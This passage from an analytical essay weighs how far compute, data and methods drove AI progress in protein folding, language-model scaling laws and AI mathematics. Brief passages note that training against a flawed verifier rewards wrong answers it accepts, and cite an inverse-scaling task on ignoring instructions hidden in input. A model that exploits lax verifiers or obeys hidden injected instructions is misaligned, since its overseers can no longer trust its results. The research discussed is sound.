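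Additional related sequences improve prediction accuracy most when few are available. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy drops substantially with fewer than about 30 related sequences, while having more than about 100 adds little. When they removed both environmental databases, most predictions hardly changed, but a few lost more than 20 GDT points.

At $100,000 each, 140,000 laboratory structures would cost $14 billion, about 175,000 times couteiral's estimate of the cost of training AlphaFold 2. Biologists paid for these structures over several decades, mostly for purposes other than prediction. By 2018, predicting the structures of single proteins with many known relatives seems to have been insight-bound. The data existed and training was affordable, but nobody had a method that used the data well enough. The problem reached that point only because laboratories had already done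 most of the expensive work.

### Replacing the special parts with scale

If Sutton is right, general methods should eventually make AlphaFold 2's specialized parts unnecessary. DeepMind has already removed some of them. Its ablations suggested that the Evoformer worked mostly on geometry, so for AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, the team cut back the processing of alignments and used a simpler block for the rest, and accuracy improved. AlphaFold 3 also replaced the structure module with a more general transformer that starts from random positions and gradually removes the noise. But it kept the alignments and the triangle updates.

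*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, went much further, using ordinary transformer blocks with no alignments, pair table, triangle updates or built-in treatment of rotation. It also starts from random atom positions and moves them step by step into a protein structure. The team rotated the training examples at random so that the network could learn that orientation doesn't matter.

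They trained versions with between 100 million and 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and tested them on 70 proteins from the 2020 CASP contest and 183 from CAMEO, a continuous test that is generally easier. The table gives mean GDT_TS scores, and includes ESMFold, an earlier program that also works without alignments but keeps the special pair processing:

| Program | CASP 2020 | CAMEO 2022 |
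|---|---|---|
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | 51.3 | 74.6 |
| SimpleFold, 360 million | 58.5 | 78.2 |
| SimpleFold, 1.1 billion | 60.7 | 79.3 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion | 63.9 | 80.2 |
| ESMFold | 62.2 | 82.6 |
| AlphaFold 2 | 78.3 | 84.4 |

Making SimpleFold's network larger improved results throughout, especially on the harder CASP proteins. SimpleFold also did about as well as ESMFold, slightly better on one test and slightly worse on the other. This is decent evidence that a plain transformer can replace the special pair processing when neither program uses alignments.

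SimpleFold is 14.4 points behind AlphaFold 2 on the CASP proteins. Between its smallest and largest versions, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 8.5 points. At that rate, it would need to be about 50 times larger to catch up. Gains have been slower since the 360-million-parameter version, and at that slower rate it would need to be nearly 300 times larger. Both estimates may be too low, since the largest version also trained on about four times as many structures as the others.

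SimpleFold depends on specialised programs for its training data as well. Only about 160,000 of its training structures came from laboratories, while nearly 9 million were predictions, mostly from AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. This is distillation, so a full account of SimpleFold's compute and ideas has to include those behind the models that made the predictions. SimpleFold also relies on ESM2, a language model with 3 billion parameters trained on protein sequences. It needs no alignment when it runs because ESM2 has already learned much of the same evolutionary information from those sequences.

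The experiment therefore shows that a general network can learn a lot from AlphaFold 2's predictions, but not that anyone could have trained such a network in 2020, before those predictions existed. A fairer test would be to train a plain transformer on laboratory structures and raw sequences alone.

*SeedFold* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance, instead kept AlphaFold 3's general design and made it bigger. It compared widening the network, so that it stores more numbers about each pair of positions, with deepening it by adding layers. Doubling the width from 128 to 256 numbers improved accuracy more than doubling the number of main layers from 48 to 96, although both versions trained at the same speed. Doubling the width again to 512 helped less, and deepening the final coordinate-building stage helped least.

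The researchers suggest that more layers added so little because recycling already passes the network's results through the same layers many times. A forecaster who had scaled only the depth might have concluded that the method had reached its limit, when scaling the width would have led them to expect further progress.

SeedFold used 26.5 million training examples, 147 times the number of laboratory structures available to it. Most were again AlphaFold 2's predictions. When the team removed the predicted structures partway through training, accuracy on single proteins fell immediately. SeedFold and AlphaFold 3 scored as follows on FoldBench, a test that also covers other molecules:

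| Task | AlphaFold 3 | SeedFold |
|---|---|---|
| Single proteins (lDDT) | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Two proteins together | 72.9% | 74.0% |
| Antibodies and their targets | 47.9% | 53.2% |
| Proteins and small molecules | 64.9% | 63.1% |
| Proteins and RNA | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| Proteins and DNA | 79.2% | 72.6% |
| RNA alone (lDDT) | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Each percentage is the share of predictions that met the test's standard for a good match. Scaling barely improved results on single proteins, where there was little room for improvement, but gave a useful gain on antibodies. SeedFold also did better on proteins bound to RNA, but worse on RNA alone and on DNA, with or without a protein. A second version of SeedFold, with a form of triangle attention that uses less compute, scored 66.5% on small molecules, so the model's design still affects the results.

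### What "largely solved" left out

In 2020, CASP co-founder John Moult said that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* revisited that claim in August 2026. Moult still thinks DeepMind achieved what it set out to do. He says it chose a problem where it could tell clearly whether it had succeeded, which is also one of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis's criteria for choosing scientific problems.

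The claim covered predicting a protein's likely structure, as CASP measured it. Many proteins switch between several shapes or work as parts of larger structures, and researchers still struggle to predict these shape changes or how other molecules will bind. Moult says that a "whole string" of such problems "certainly aren't fully solved yet". AlphaFold predicts a protein chain's final shape but not how it folds into that shape, which couteiral regards as a separate, unsolved problem.

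The main public archive, for example, held only 1,664 RNA structures when Ahdritz and colleagues wrote. They hoped that OpenFold's success with small training sets meant the same approach could work for molecules with little data. But AlphaFold 3 scored 0.53 on RNA in FoldBench, lower than the 0.64 that OpenFold reached after training on 1,000 protein chains. The tests aren't strictly comparable, and FoldBench includes only 14 RNA molecules. Still, OpenFold's protein chains had rich sequence alignments, so the number of known structures may not be the only thing limiting RNA prediction.

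Fold-switching proteins are difficult for a different reason. The same sequence can take two very different shapes, and perhaps 4–5% of proteins do this. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026) describes a test in which versions of AlphaFold produced about 300,000 structures for 92 such proteins. They found the alternative shape for only 35% of the proteins, even though it had been in the training data. For proteins whose alternative shape had not been in the training data, they found it for one out of seven. Producing thousands of predictions per protein evidently did not make up for lacking the right information.

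Lee and Porter conclude that AlphaFold mostly finds alternative shapes by matching sequences to structures it has memorised. Wayment-Steele and colleagues argue that it can infer them from coevolution when given only a selected group of related sequences. Lee and Porter tested this with CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 trained on data with alternative shapes removed. They used the twelve groups of sequences that Wayment-Steele's team had highlighted to generate 1,200 structures, none of which matched the experiments. This is good evidence against the coevolution claim for the two proteins involved.

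CFold did predict 57% of alternative shapes in a broader test, mostly where parts of a protein moved without refolding. So memorisation can't explain every success, but large changes of shape remain a problem. SimpleFold has not solved this problem either. Lee and Porter found that it missed the alternative shapes of two proteins, KaiB and Mad2, that AlphaFold-based methods can predict. They also report that AI models failed to predict important changes of shape at the most recent CASP contest at the time.

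Drugs and other small molecules have no evolutionary relatives, so an alignment can't show where they touch a protein. AlphaFold 3 often puts them in roughly the right place, but couteiral describes a test suggesting that its predictions don't depend on the chemistry that makes them bind. Researchers took a protein that binds ATP, a molecule that supplies cells with energy, and replaced every amino acid in the binding pocket with the smallest one, which removed the groups that hold ATP in place. AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs still put ATP in the pocket, and did so even when the researchers filled it with bulky amino acids that left no room for ATP.

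The effects of small changes to a drug are also hard to predict. In one case, adding a single methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogens) changed a drug's potency 250-fold. Physics-based programs can explain the difference, but couteiral says AlphaFold-like models can't even predict how the molecule's position changes.

couteiral argues that the main obstacle is the reliance on coevolution, not a shortage of compute or data. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of AlphaFold, has raised more than $2 billion, yet progress since AlphaFold 2 has been modest compared with the money spent. Its latest system, IsoDDE, reportedly doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases. The company has published too little for outsiders to tell whether the gain came from a better method or from its private data.

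Antibodies complicate this argument. They change too quickly for coevolution to help much, but AlphaFold 3 is still useful for designing them. couteiral's explanation is that the model has learned to recognise stable structures and can choose well when only a few loops of the protein can vary. If that's right, it has learned some physics from structures alone and might learn more from additional structures.

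A British project called OpenBind intends to find out whether predicting drug binding is largely data-bound. It plans to use robots to measure how small molecules sit in proteins and how strongly they bind, eventually producing a couple of thousand structures a week. At 2,000 a week, it would take a little over two years to match the roughly 240,000 structures now in the public archive. If existing methods then improve sharply, the lack of data was the main limit, but better data alone won't be enough if they keep placing molecules in pockets that can't hold them.

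## Language models and their scaling laws

A language model is a program trained to predict how a text continues. Its training data cost far less to collect than protein structures did, because people had already written it. Models built on a design called the Transformer also kept improving as developers made them larger. Researchers have therefore measured the effect of compute most carefully in language models. They mostly measure prediction error, which matters to users only if it affects what a model can do. Anyone who expects more compute to produce expert work has to show that compute reduces this error, that a smaller error leads to better test scores, and that better scores mean the model can do what experts do.

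### What a scaling law predicts

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss would be 0.69 if p were always 50%, and 2.30 if p were always 10%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along smooth power laws as they added parameters, text or compute. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute reduced the loss by about 11%. The network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference. They recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger model and relatively little for more training text.

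Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that this advice was wrong. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, mostly larger than Kaplan's, and found that parameters and text should grow at the same rate. Part of the disagreement arose because Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule however much text a model saw, which made training on smaller amounts of text look less effective than it was.

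Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula, often called the Chinchilla law after the model they built to test their conclusions:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and training text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to limited training text. The team fitted the constants to its experiments and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

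Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so increasing both tenfold takes a hundred times the compute. The formula gives these results:

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9×10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
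| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9×10²⁵ | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9×10²⁷ | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |
| unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 0 | 0 | 1.69 |

A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of 14.4% for the correct token, and a loss of 1.81 to 16.3%. A perfect predictor would reach only 18.5%. The model in the third row would need about twelve times the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The formula can also describe a data-bound model. With only 1.4 trillion tokens of text, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.85.

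Chinchilla shows that a better method can improve results with the same compute. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a predicted loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a test with questions from 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

The constants are less certain than they look. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original results from the colours on a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69. DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early, as one of its lead researchers confirmed, and rounding the published constants made the fit worse. With the new constants, the formula gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for a model with ten times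 the parameters and text. The original formula predicted 1.81 for the larger model, which no model could reach if the floor is 1.82.

The corrected fit supports DeepMind's practical advice. It recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. That ratio stays nearly constant across compute budgets because the exponents α and β are almost equal, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives.

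Extrapolating the formula adds further errors. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula, when fit to small runs, predicts larger ones less accurately as the gap in compute widens. Small experiments can also hide a scaling law. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters, using many combinations of settings such as the learning rate. With four combinations per size they saw no scaling law, with 64 they saw a rough one, and with 256 the law predicted the larger models accurately. The smallest models were the hardest to tune. A team that tries too few settings may therefore conclude that its method doesn't scale when it does.

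### Straight lines on logarithmic charts

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in January 2025 that the logarithmic axes of scaling charts make very poor returns hard to see. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. He also noted that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. He argued that people in most fields would see the need for such increases as a sign that the approach was scaling badly.

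The usual reply is that compute has grown exponentially too, as it did in chess. At the recent rate of fivefold a year, a 70-fold increase takes about two years and eight months. Ord accepts that progress has been fast, but counts the growth in compute as a cost. He also accepts that the spending can make sense, since the largest experiments in 2020 were still far smaller than a big company could afford and the potential benefits were enormous. The two sides mostly agree about the scaling curve but differ over how impressive it is. A forecast depends on how many more times developers can afford to multiply their compute.

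Halving the total loss is also a misleading target, because the loss can never fall below E. By the Chinchilla formula, a hundred times the compute halves the part of the loss that training can remove, from 0.25 to 0.12. That is still a large increase in compute, but far smaller than a millionfold one. A small reduction in loss may also be very valuable if it lets a model do a task it couldn't do before.

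### From loss to test scores

A language model's score on a test does not always rise predictably as its loss falls. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed a smooth, predictable curve on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

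Some of this irregularity came from how the experiments were set up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, changed direction in one study but followed a clean curve in another that offered more answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had no apparent trend in the second study only because its models covered a narrow range of losses. The 39% figure therefore describes one set of experiments, not language tasks in general.

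In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple got better results by predicting benchmark scores directly from training compute. They fitted curves for twelve popular benchmarks and tested the curves on models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was about two percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school maths problems.

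Their formula is −ln Q = A/C^α, where Q is the model's accuracy, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, they rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores zero.

A curve of this kind can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Suppose a problem has ten steps, all of which must be right, and each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln p, where p is the chance of getting one step right:

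| Relative compute | One step right | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 71% | 3% |
| 100 | 84% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 65% |

Both columns follow the same law, since requiring ten steps only multiplies −ln p by ten. But researchers who marked only the final answers would see almost no correct answers from the first two models and then what looked like a new ability. Some apparent jumps disappear with a more gradual measure, but Lourie and colleagues cite others that don't.

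The two studies are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training method fixed, used well-known benchmarks and predicted less than one order of magnitude ahead. They also fitted their curves only to runs that scored at least five percentage points above guessing. Their method can extend a curve that has started to rise, but it can't predict when scores will start to rise on a task that every current model fails. They cite one much longer extrapolation, in which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from runs with a thousandth of the compute, although results on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale.

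Loss is most useful for comparing models trained on the same text. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that such models have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even when their architectures differ. The link is weaker when the training text differs, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites models with identical loss that performed very differently on tests. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), further training a model to follow instructions can also shift its scores substantially with no change in the compute used for initial training.

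### Tasks on which larger models did worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest to find tasks on which larger models did worse. The contest received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11. In one winning task, the prompt redefines a familiar symbol, for example by setting π to 462, and then asks a question that depends on the new meaning. In another, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Small models usually copied the mistake, while larger ones more often corrected it. People found the tasks easy and agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

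McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models fail at these two tasks because they have learned more strongly how text usually continues. In other winning tasks, models could mistake an easier problem for the real one, copy faulty reasoning from their training text, or follow misleading examples in the prompt.

Many of these trends reversed with more scale. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested models trained with up to five times as much compute, and only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling. They attribute the recoveries to easier problems within the harder ones. One winning task, for example, adds "not" to ordinary quiz questions. A small model may only guess, a medium one may give the right answer to the original question, and a large one may take the "not" into account.

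But performance can also improve with model size up to a point and then decline, as it did on a task in which the model should ignore instructions hidden in its input. Extending the curves from smaller models would have given wrong forecasts for both kinds of task.

### What better methods and data contributed

Compute and methods improved together in language modelling, as they did in chess. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models, they could account for less than a tenfold reduction. They argue that much of the gap comes from innovations that save more compute in larger runs.

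To estimate these savings at the scale of 2023 models, they extended the curves from their experiments and combined them with published estimates. Savings multiply, so the shares in this table are calculated on a logarithmic scale:

| Innovation | Reduction in compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer replaces LSTM | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of parameters and text replaces Kaplan's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
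| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The first two innovations account for 88% of the total. If that's right, much of the measured progress in methods between 2017 and 2023 came from using the same two ideas with more and more compute. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the saving from all the innovations at perhaps only 20-fold.

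The result conflicts with Ord's claim that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a constant factor but leave the poor scaling unchanged. The Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM means that at least one innovation improved the scaling itself.

The measured speed of progress also depends on the baseline model. Transformers that use only part of the network for each token, known as mixture-of-experts models, need about half as much compute as ordinary ones at any scale. If developers kept building them with more compute each year but never improved the design, their efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

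A newsletter from Epoch AI finds the argument suggestive but questions the extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments with no more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP and drew conclusions about runs of 10²³ FLOP. Small errors in the slopes become large errors when extrapolated that far. The experiments also didn't test the effect of better training data, which may have been just as important.

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2 and has a fairly similar design. The newsletter's author guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 roughly a million times more efficient. He doubts that design changes could account for so much and thinks data is an important part of the explanation, since developers now filter web text carefully and generate much of their own training material.

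Distillation can also save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, distilled from the larger model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT.

The newsletter also compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which came out five years earlier and used about as much training compute. The newer model scores much higher on MMLU, which implies that the compute needed to reach a given score fell two- to fivefold per year. Because gpt-oss-20b had a better design, better data and additional training after the initial stage, the comparison shows that something other than the amount of training compute mattered, but not which of these did.

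In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of compute from that of other factors, using models from across the industry. They first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale that rates both models and benchmarks. A model should score about 50% on a benchmark with the same rating. The scale allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

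Ho and colleagues then looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models within a family differ in compute but share methods and data. On average, ten times the compute added 0.39 points. The best models across the industry improved by about 0.55 points a year. They estimate that about 0.3 of this would have happened without any growth in compute, which attributes slightly more than half of the progress to methods and data.

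That share is very uncertain. Depending on the LLaMA family, methods and data added between 0.1 and 0.5 points a year, roughly a fifth to nine tenths of the total. The corresponding saving in compute was about sixfold a year, with a range from none to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues also assumed that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which Gundlach's results contradict.

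### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 is a rare example of a newer model that is better than its predecessor but probably used less training compute. The compute comparison is an estimate by Epoch AI, as OpenAI hasn't published figures for either model.

On the scale built by Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 at a high reasoning setting. The difference of 0.56 is about a year's normal progress. The LLaMA results suggest that achieving it by scaling alone would have taken about 28 times as much compute, though the estimate ranges from 16 to 100 times depending on the model family. Even o1-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, scores 2.16, slightly above GPT-4.5.

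GPT-5 and o1-mini are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, so they use more compute for each answer. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against the idea that a better model needs a bigger training run, but weaker evidence against the importance of compute in general. Training compute also excludes the compute used in the experiments OpenAI needed to develop the method.

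With reasoning models, the best scores also rose slightly faster than the overall trend predicted. Ho and colleagues extended the trend from the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models appeared, and compared it with the following year's progress. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. In the full data, the rate of improvement nearly doubled around April 2024. However, their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so the exact date deserves little weight.

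### From test scores to expert work

The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on the scale developed by Ho and colleagues but is numbered differently. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167 for that model, compared with 150 for GPT-5. The index is useful for tracking progress after models reach the top of individual benchmarks.

But the index compares models with one another and with benchmarks, so no score means "expert-level". A single number also hides differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models do better than expected from their overall ratings on a programming benchmark and worse on one that includes images. The underlying tests favour mathematics and reasoning, are often unrealistic, and cover only a small part of the work people pay for.

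Ho and colleagues found that their ratings explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon measures how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. This correlation is a good reason to think that benchmark scores reflect more than skill at taking tests, though the ratings and time horizons both come from tasks with clear marking criteria.

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, comes closer to professional work. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks based on their own jobs, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Others in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025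 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

These figures are the most direct evidence here that language models can produce expert-level work, but OpenAI calculated them for its own models. The tasks also come with full instructions and all the necessary files, and the model makes a single attempt. Professionals often have to find out what a client needs, notice that a document is missing, or revise their work after criticism. A win rate also doesn't measure how serious the failures are. A lawyer whose briefs are usually slightly better than a colleague's could win most comparisons even if a few briefs cited cases that don't exist, which could get the lawyer fired.

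GDPval also can't yet show how much models improve at professional work with more compute. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the training compute of these models, so outsiders can't plot the scores against compute or tell how much of the rise from under half to 83% came from larger training runs, better methods, better data or more reasoning on each task.

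## Mathematics

A computer can often check the answer to a mathematics problem, whereas judging a legal brief takes another lawyer. A developer can have a language model make thousands of attempts at a problem and keep only those that pass the check. In 2024 the best systems were solving competition problems written for school students. By late 2026 they were answering questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades, sometimes using millions of dollars' worth of computing.

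### Training on answers that a computer can check

Developers train reasoning models with a method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program marks each attempt. In a common version of the method, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer earns none, and each attempt's score is its points minus the average. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the steps in attempts with positive scores more likely and the steps in the others less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

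As these models improved, they also spent longer on each problem, according to OpenAI's Noam Brown in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). The company's first reasoning model, o1, took seconds, while the one it tried on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad took hours. OpenAI reports that this later model solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal, with very little training specific to the contest.

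Generating many attempts at a problem is useful only with a verifier, a quick and dependable way to check them. A program can check a numerical answer against an answer key. Proofs are harder to check, so developers often use Lean, a programming language for writing out every step of an argument. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which helped the company reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 olympiad, combined a language model with a search like AlphaZero's and wrote its proofs in Lean. For the hardest problems, it trained for days on variations of each problem before finding a proof.

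### What repeated attempts can buy

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table gives some examples:

| Chance per try (p) | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
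| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If each try succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p tries on average. At $10 a try, a problem with p = 0.001 costs about $10,000 to solve, which makes it compute-bound for almost any research group. A problem with p = 10⁻⁹ costs $10 billion, so it is insight-bound for nearly everyone. p is rarely zero, because a program that typed random characters could eventually produce any proof, but its chance of typing a particular 1,000-character proof from 100 symbols is 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰.

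The formula assumes that the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. An average p can be misleading if problems differ. If a model succeeds on 0.1% of its tries across ten problems, it may have p = 0.001 on each, and 1,000 tries per problem would then solve about six of them. It may instead have p = 0.01 on one problem and zero on the other nine, and the same number of tries would solve only one.

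Attempts that build on one another can do far better than the formula predicts. Suppose a proof has ten steps and a model has a 10% chance of finding each one. It would complete the proof in one try only once in ten billion. If a verifier can check each step separately, the model needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in all. But a person or a model first has to break the proof into the right ten steps.

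The formula also assumes that the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. If p is 0.001 and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers, 1,000 tries will produce about one correct solution and ten wrong ones that the verifier accepts. More tries increase both numbers. Training against such a verifier can make this problem worse, because it also rewards the wrong answers the verifier accepts.

Even a proof that Lean accepts can be a proof of the wrong statement. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A person therefore has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Checking a proof can also require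 a large computer. When Anthropic sent Buzzard 13 million lines of Lean code proving the real theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he had to borrow one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### How far reinforcement learning scales

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how scores rise with this kind of training. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

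R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R(C) is the score after training compute C, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If R₀ is 20%, A is 60% and B is 1, the score is 40% at C = M, 56% with ten times as much compute, and 59.6% with a hundred times as much. For this training method, a target of 55% is compute-bound, but no amount of compute will raise the score to 70%.

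Khatri and colleagues found that some changes to the method raised the performance ceiling, while others mainly reduced the compute needed to approach it. With a stable method, they could predict the result of a long run from its earlier stages. A developer can therefore predict one method's ceiling early, but a different method may have a higher one.

Ord argued in October 2025 that the returns to reinforcement learning are poor. On OpenAI's chart for o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score on a competition test from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute.

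Developers could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning because it started as a tiny part of training costs. Once it costs as much as the initial training, as xAI's chart suggested it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. Ord estimated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a million times as much reinforcement-learning compute. He concluded that most further gains from compute would have to come from longer reasoning, which users pay for every time they run the model.

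The million-fold figure combines several rough conversions, and OpenAI had removed the compute figures from its chart. The ratio between the two slopes is better supported, since Ord found a similar pattern when he compared o1 with o3 and o3 with GPT-5. Models have become much better at mathematics since he wrote, but this doesn't refute him, because the gains may have come from longer reasoning or from better training methods, and developers don't publish enough for outsiders to tell which.

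Researchers also disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after the training. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given many tries. Training seems to have raised the chance of success per try on problems the models could already sometimes solve, and lowered it on some of the others.

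Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model had failed in every attempt. Neither experiment can distinguish a p of zero from a very small one. For someone with limited compute, this distinction hardly matters, because raising p from one in a billion to one in a hundred cuts the average number of attempts needed from a billion to a hundred.

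### From set problems to open ones

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of difficult original problems whose answers a program can check. The hardest problems, in Tier 4, are research-level. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, and it later solved the last problem no model had solved. The corrections addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but errors on that scale can't explain most of the rise.

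Claims about open problems need more care than claims about problems with known answers, because a verifier can confirm that a proof is right but not that it is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing solutions that the person who maintains the list of Erdős problems had missed.

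Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős tests models on 68 open problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two on a fixed budget and reportedly solved five across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total. That is more than $44,000 per solution, including failed attempts. Spending more can therefore produce solutions to some open problems, and the three additional solutions suggest that the chance of success per attempt was small but not negligible for a few problems.

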